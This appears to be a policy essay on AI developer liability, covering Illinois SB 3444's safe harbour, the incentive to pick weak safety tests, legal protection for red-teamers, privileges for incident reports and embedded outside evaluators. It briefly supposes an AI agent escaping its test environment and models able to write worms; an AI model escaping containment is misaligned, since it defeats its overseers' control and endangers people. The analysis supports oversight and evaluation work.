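Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for certain "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore be liable for a disaster that caused $900 million in property damage but not for one that caused $1 billion.

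The bill's conditions for protection were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of testing procedures, and the bill set no minimum standard for the tests. The developer had to follow its protocol before release, but protection did not depend on following it afterwards. The developer could also skip the requirements for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated, which gave it a reason not to look very hard for differences.

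Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Experts told Fortune that it set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026)), though people are likely to oppose an exemption when asked about it without its conditions. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI later called its blanket support an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield. The bill went to a Senate panel on AI and social media in February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026)). That summer, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits.

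### How a weak test could buy immunity

Critics of safe harbours worry that developers will pass an easy test and keep the protection. The earlier worm example shows how strong that incentive is. One model in ten can write the worm. Releasing such a model causes $100 million of expected harm, which safeguards costing $20 million would prevent. Suppose the law protects any developer that runs some test and adds the safeguards if the result is positive.

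| Test | Developer's average cost for safeguards | Average harm left to victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 70% of dangerous models | $2.3 million | $3 million | $5.3 million |
| Detects 40% of dangerous models | $1.7 million | $6 million | $7.7 million |
| Never flags any model | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

A worse test saves the developer money, even before counting the cost of running it, but increases the victims' losses. Without the safe harbour, a developer certain to pay for the harm would bear those losses as well as its own costs, and so would choose the best test.

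Government approval of the certifiers could limit this problem. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly because nobody yet knows which approach works best, and proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom. They would have to be strong, since developers choosing among certifiers have the incentive shown in the table.

In Texas, a manufacturer that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk is presumed not liable for a defective design. The injured person can rebut this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator. A similar rule for AI would let the dairy show that the approved test involved hardly any elicitation. It would give developers less certainty than full immunity, but also a reason to care whether the test was any good.

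The protection should also cover only the harms that the test measured. A developer that qualified for it with a virology test should not be able to use it as a defense against the dairy's claim.

### Protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers also face legal risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out that AI companies' terms of service restrict much of what red-teamers do. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce malware could lose their account or receive a letter from the company's lawyers.

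"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a trusted outside body could vet applicants, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

This safe harbour is much easier to defend than one for developers, because no injured person loses a claim. It also addresses one of Wagner's worries about toxic chemicals, that victims have only the manufacturer's research to rely on. But a company's promise does not bind prosecutors or waive anyone else's rights. In October 2024, the US government declined to exempt AI safety research from the copyright law against bypassing technical locks, although the Copyright Office doubted that the law covered much of this research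 anyway.

A company that invites outside research also gives up some control over what it knows. If a researcher emails it a working jailbreak, the company has actual notice of the problem from that day, and a jury will want to know how the company responded.

### Keeping safety reports out of court

Judges have mostly refused to create a privilege for companies' reviews of their own failings, but legislatures have created such privileges for particular industries. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Patients who sue generally cannot get that analysis or use it in court, but they can still get their medical records and other documents that the hospital keeps separately.

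A federal inspector's review in 2019 found that more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. This is reasonable evidence that the privilege gets hospitals to share information, but weaker evidence that patients are safer, since it rests on the hospitals' own opinions.

In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the federal act's privilege to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep. If Congress passed a similar act for AI, courts might likewise refuse to protect the reports that SB 53 requires.

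In aviation, federal law separates learning from blame by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages over the matters they cover. Its investigators' factual findings can still be admitted as evidence, so the protection mostly covers the Board's conclusions about the cause, which families have to prove with their own experts. The Board's work can also matter in later cases, as in *Benavides*, where its recommendations after an earlier crash helped to show that Tesla had received a warning.

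Pilots and other aviation workers can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise a person who reports an accidental violation within ten days. The programme excludes accidents and crimes, and it does not protect people from lawsuits.

An AI privilege modelled on these laws would hurt injured people's cases more than the existing laws do. A patient has her own medical records, and a crash leaves wreckage and flight data that government investigators examine. The dairy depends far more on the developer's files. If a privilege covered all evaluations, the dairy could not use the engineer's report on the worm as evidence. It would then struggle to prove that the developer knew of the danger, and would probably not win punitive damages.

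A narrower privilege could cover only the analysis that a developer sends to a shared safety organisation after an incident. The test transcripts, scores, logs and release documents would remain available to plaintiffs. Developers could then tell their rivals how an agent had escaped without giving plaintiffs an admission to use in court. The dairy would lose what might be the clearest account of what went wrong, but its expert could work from the same raw records.

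The case for even this narrow privilege is strongest for near misses. If an agent gets out of its test environment and staff stop it before it reaches anyone, other laboratories can learn from the analysis of the incident, and there is no victim who needs that analysis for a lawsuit. Someone harmed in a later incident might want it to prove that the developer had been warned, so the law should leave the fact and date of the near miss open to discovery.

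### Extra damages for failing to investigate

A legislature or court could instead impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate their models' risks or to hire independent evaluators, an option Ramakrishnan discusses. In the example, an untested release costs $12 million and testing costs $15 million, so testing would be cheaper if courts multiplied the damages by more than 1.25 whenever the company had not tested. With the less accurate test, which raises the cost of testing to $33 million, the multiplier would have to exceed 2.75.

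With a multiplier that high, a company that caused $500 million of harm would owe nearly $1.4 billion. The approach therefore works best for moderate harms caused by companies rich enough to pay.

It would also be much easier to prove that a developer hired no independent evaluator than that it investigated too little, because the second raises Pierce's question about where the duty to test stops. Tying the extra damages to hiring an evaluator would be more predictable, but a developer could satisfy the rule by paying for a superficial review. California's designated auditors might eventually help, because a court could ask whether the evaluator met the state's criteria for competence and independence.

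Even large extra damages apply only when a victim can trace the harm to the model. Ramakrishnan concludes that changing liability rules cannot adequately solve the problem. Government bodies or credibly neutral experts should have the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two developers have moved some way towards this voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They publish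 independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Once an evaluator tells a developer that its model can write a worm, the developer has actual knowledge of that capability, even if the published version is delayed or redacts the finding. If the developer asks for a delay and keeps selling the model in the meantime without adding safeguards, the dairy's lawyers can use the dates to show the jury that it sold the model after learning what it could do.

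A long delay in publishing one company's evaluation can affect other developers differently. Until the results are published, rivals with similar models can say that nobody outside that company knew of the danger. Publication removes that excuse and so extends the evaluation's legal effect to them.

Embedded evaluators also create a second set of files. The dairy could subpoena METR's notes and question its staff under oath. A confidentiality agreement would not by itself prevent this, though a judge could restrict who saw the material. If the developer had lost its transcripts, the evaluator might still have copies, unless the developer had restricted it to reading them on the developer's machines. Illinois's audit law expressly lets developers impose such restrictions, including limits on note-taking and copying.

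Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. But examiners work for the government, and banks cannot choose them or end their access. A legal privilege also keeps much of what examiners write from people suing the bank, and METR has no such protection. Its staff may therefore have to decide how frankly to write about a company whose cooperation they need, knowing that a plaintiff might read it.

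Evaluators could also be sued. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in a new pair of shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for endorsing them carelessly. An auditor that vouched for an AI model's safeguards after a superficial check might face a similar claim from a user who relied on its approval. That risk would encourage careful work, but it could also deter small nonprofits, which do much of the independent testing and could not survive one large verdict.
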